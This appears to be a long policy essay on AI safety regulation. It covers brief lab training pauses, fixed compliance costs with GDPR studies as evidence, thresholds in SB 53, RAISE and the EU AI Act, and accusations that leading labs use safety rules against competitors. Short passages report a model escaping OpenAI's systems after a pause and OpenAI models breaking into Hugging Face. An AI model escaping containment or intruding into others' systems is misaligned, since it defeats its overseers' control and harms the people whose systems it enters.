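One of Belrose's predictions came true on a small scale when Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and lost some of the work that reveals dangerous behaviour. The loss offset only part of the pause's benefit, because the tests restarted within weeks in safer conditions. OpenAI avoided some of the same loss by moving its safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

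No meaningful overhang could have formed, because chips usually improve by about 1 percent in two weeks and OpenAI kept working on other things throughout. There is also no evidence that the pauses caused researchers or training to move to less careful laboratories. The permanent pause Barnett discusses did not happen either, since OpenAI's two halts to training ended within weeks.

The September escape is the most troubling result, but it is better evidence that the August pause was too short than that it backfired. OpenAI resumed work with faults still in its systems, and a model found one of them. Without the pause, the same faults would probably have existed, with weaker monitoring. The pause would have backfired only if it had made people careless, for example by convincing them that the problem was solved, and nobody has reported that.

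The companies kept some of the new precautions. The restarted training had no internet access, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed isolated research environments and close monitoring among the company's standard safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that these precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

This is weak evidence about the pause that Belrose opposed. The companies chose when to stop, decided when it was safe to resume, and gave up only a few weeks of some kinds of work. A government that stopped all large training runs for several years would face the overhang and foreign rivals, and these pauses were too short to show the effects of either. Anthropic now supports a coordinated pause or slowdown that outsiders can verify, which would at least reduce the problem that led it to weaken its own pledge.

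## Compliance costs that favour the largest firms

Some costs of obeying a safety rule are fixed. A company needs someone who understands the law, a written safety plan and perhaps an outside auditor, whether it has a hundred customers or a million. These costs take a larger share of a small firm's revenue, so a rule can push small firms out and leave the market to a few large ones. Other safety costs grow with the amount of work a developer does. For example, a developer that does a tenth as much work as OpenAI would pay roughly a tenth as much for the kind of monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026.

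### The same bill for two firms

Suppose a law costs every AI company $2 million a year, and each company's profit before that cost is 10 percent of its revenue.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Profit before the law | $100 million | $1 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 20% |
| Profit after the law | $98 million | loss of $1 million |

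The small firm has to raise its prices, find investors who will cover the loss, or close. With these numbers, any firm with revenue below $20 million loses money. Founders who don't expect to reach that level have less reason to start a company, and nobody can count the companies they would have started. The large firm may even gain, because if it picks up the customers of three small firms that close, it earns an extra $3 million, more than its compliance bill.

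Compliance costs usually rise with firm size, though not always in proportion. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, has cost small and midsize firms about $1.7 million and larger ones up to $70 million, according to surveys cited by MIT Sloan. A firm that pays $70 million pays about 41 times as much as one that pays $1.7 million, but it pays a smaller share of its revenue if that revenue is more than 41 times as large.

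### Would fewer AI companies be worse?

Customers who distrust a developer can switch only if a good alternative exists, as some ChatGPT users did when they moved to Claude in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Outside researchers can study a model more freely when its developer publishes the weights, and they lose that chance if open-weight developers leave the market. If only a few very large companies remained, they would also have more money and more reason to influence politics.

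But a concentrated industry might be safer. In the racing example from Armstrong and colleagues, adding an ordinary third team raised the risk of disaster. A regulator can also inspect three laboratories more thoroughly than thirty.

Fixed costs are a poor way to get this benefit because they drive out the smallest firms first, which are rarely the ones racing to build the most powerful AI. A law that closed a hundred small companies and left four frontier laboratories would give customers fewer alternatives without reducing the number of companies in the race.

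### What websites did when the GDPR arrived

Researchers have measured these effects far better for the GDPR than for any AI law. The GDPR limits how companies collect and use the personal data of people in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue. Regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018.

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and load videos, and many of these vendors collect personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, each time appearing to be a visitor from France. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, began, and about 15 percent fewer a week later.

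Sites mostly kept the biggest vendors. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Across all vendors, this index rose by 17 percent in a week, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose by 25 percent, from 348 to 436. These levels are low, partly because a site can use many vendors at once, but nearly all the benefit went to Google and Facebook. Without them, the overall index would have fallen by 6 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time.

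By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to about their starting levels. Advertising was the main exception, with 6 percent fewer vendors per site and a concentration index still 6 percent higher. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the GDPR also affected many sites outside Europe, so they trust their first-week estimates more than their later ones. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased.

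Websites chose which vendors to drop, so the increase does not show that small vendors couldn't afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because they had better products or seemed less of a legal risk. A hospital worried about an AI law could likewise buy from a famous developer, even if a small competitor has met every requirement.

### The apps that disappeared

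*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a working paper by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number available fell by about a third within a year. People had hardly used most of the apps that left, which together accounted for only 3.3 percent of usage.

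The fall in new apps may have mattered more. The rate of new releases dropped by 47 percent, and usage of new apps relative to the number of Android users fell by nearly as much. If developers had given up only on bad ideas, usage should have fallen much less. Janßen and colleagues inferred that nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts roughly halves the number of successes. Using a model, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps. The decline had not reversed by 2020, when about 60,000 new apps appeared each quarter, compared with about 200,000 before the GDPR.

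But in 2018 Google also began its first large removal of outdated apps from its store, after letting them accumulate for ten years, as a response from the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out. The number of apps had already fallen by more than 100,000 in a single day well before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar collapse.

Janßen and colleagues also lacked a clear control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38 and 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU. They took this as a sign that the law had affected developers everywhere, but the figures fit a worldwide removal of apps by Google at least as well.

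The evidence on new apps is stronger, because by late 2018 their number had fallen by about half in Apple's store too, which Google's policies can't explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said that because of the GDPR they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the law probably prevented some useful apps, but the evidence that it removed a third of existing apps is weak.

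### Did small firms pay more?

In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) came closer to testing whether compliance costs hurt small companies more than large ones, which app counts don't reveal. They studied 276,638 companies outside the EU and compared those in industries that sold a large share of their output to European consumers with those in industries that sold less.

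Profits fell by 2.1 percent at technology companies with high exposure to the European market, while sales did not change. One-off expenses went up but ordinary operating expenses did not, which is what a fixed cost would produce. Wage bills also rose, perhaps because companies hired people to handle data protection. The effect on profits was no longer detectable from 2019 onward.

The results by company size depend on how size is measured. When companies are grouped by number of employees, small ones lost about two percentage points more of their profit than large ones. When they are grouped by total assets, only small companies had a clear loss, and by sales there was no difference. Most companies in the database were large and well established, so the data could easily miss the worst effects on small ones. Frey and Presidente, whose research the bank Citi funded, did not claim to have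 proved that the GDPR caused the losses.

### What Europeans got in return

The GDPR was meant to protect privacy, and it did so to some extent. *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on online tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2026) compared publishers subject to the law with others that were not, using data on 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. Online tracking increased in both groups, but less among publishers under the GDPR, which ended up with about four fewer trackers each, or 15 percent fewer, than they would have had without the law. The law worked best against trackers that collect and share personal data and had little effect on advertising trackers.

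This may explain why the number of vendors seemed to recover so quickly in the study by Johnson and colleagues. If websites everywhere were adding vendors, European sites could return to their old numbers and still have fewer than they would have had without the law. The true gain may be larger than 15 percent, because Batikas and colleagues found that sites aimed at people outside the EU also cut their connections to vendors.

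Weak enforcement limited the gain. HEC Paris reports that the number of trackers fell after Google received a €50 million fine in 2019 and later rose again. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location, fell only from about 50 to 44 percent, and it had already been falling before the law.

Market concentration may have cancelled some of the privacy benefit. Google's advertising platform was on 78 percent of the sites that Johnson and colleagues scanned, so if a person's favourite sites dropped four small trackers, Google might still have tracked them on most sites. But nothing in these studies suggests that the GDPR left people with less privacy than before. Whether the benefit was worth the lost apps and profits is a separate question. Mert Demirer, an economist who found that the law had raised software companies' data costs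 by 24 percent, told MIT Sloan that his work "has nothing to say about its benefits for consumers".

### Who is exempt from the AI laws

The GDPR applies to companies of every size, but the main AI safety laws place their heaviest duties on a few developers. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a full safety plan, while smaller ones have lighter reporting duties. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold.

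The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models regardless of the developer's revenue. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then test it for dangers, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of smaller general-purpose models still have to document them, with some exemptions for open-weight models.

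The two-firm example therefore hardly applies to the American laws. The small firm would pay nothing, and even a $5 million compliance bill would be only 1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. At a 10 percent profit margin, that company would need another $50 million in revenue to cover the bill, so it might prefer to stay just below the threshold. But a company whose revenue doubles every year would add that much to its annual revenue in about seven weeks.

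As chips get cheaper, a fixed computing threshold gradually comes to cover smaller developers unless someone raises it. A revenue threshold can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. In 2025, for example, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion, although it had not released a product.

Fixed costs are a more serious problem in the part of the EU's AI Act that covers "high-risk" uses, such as software for hiring. A ten-person specialist firm must meet most of the same requirements as a large company, although it can submit simpler documents. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, estimated that a small firm would pay up to €400,000 to deploy one such system. The estimate relied on a study for the European Commission. The researchers who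 conducted that study objected that most of this sum was the cost of setting up a quality-management system, which some firms already have. The Commission, which had written the law, also had an interest in how expensive it appeared.

### The charge against the leading laboratories

Critics in 2026 accused the largest AI companies of asking for safety measures in order to hold back their competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reported that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were cheaper to use and were catching up. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that they were a little over four months behind the best closed American models. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned American officials about Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI reportedly supported tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips.

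Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies' calls to slow down came at a "very suspicious" time. She thought they had both real safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thought many of the companies' views were sincere but warned against letting them form "a safety cartel".

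Anthropic had answered an earlier version of this charge in October 2025, when David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to get rules that suited it. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had proposed an early form of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork. It is less convincing about open-weight developers, because a start-up that gives away a model comparable to Claude competes with Anthropic rather than buying from it.

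A company's motive is also a poor guide to what its proposal would do. Matthew Petti, writing in Reason in September 2026, thought many AI researchers hold an "almost religious belief" in the coming of superintelligence. He expected their proposals, though sincere, to leave AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly" and to deprive the public of technology it could use to defend itself. Conversely, a company that wants to burden its rivals may ask for a rule that also protects the public.

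Some measures are likely to favour the leading laboratories more than others. A duty to publish a safety plan gives them little protection from competition, because an open-weight developer can publish one too, and a company as large as Alibaba can easily afford it. Limits on chip exports hurt Chinese competitors directly, whatever safety precautions they take. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would protect the leading laboratories most, because no open-weight developer could comply, however much it spent.

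Such a rule might still be justified. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its training to refuse harmful requests, and people already share versions altered in this way. Supporters say these versions help security researchers. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this was plausible but that she didn't "really buy it", because misuse is so hard to prevent once a model is public. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's closed models. A regulator would have to compare the misuse that a ban on open weights would prevent with the research, competition and independent scrutiny it would end, and nobody has measured either well.

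So far, safety laws do not seem to have shielded the leading firms from competition. SB 53 had been in force for about nine months when Mozilla found that the gap between those firms' models and open-weight models had narrowed. Many open-weight models come from China, where a Californian law has little influence on developers, so the finding is better evidence of how weak the protection is than of how American open-weight developers have fared.
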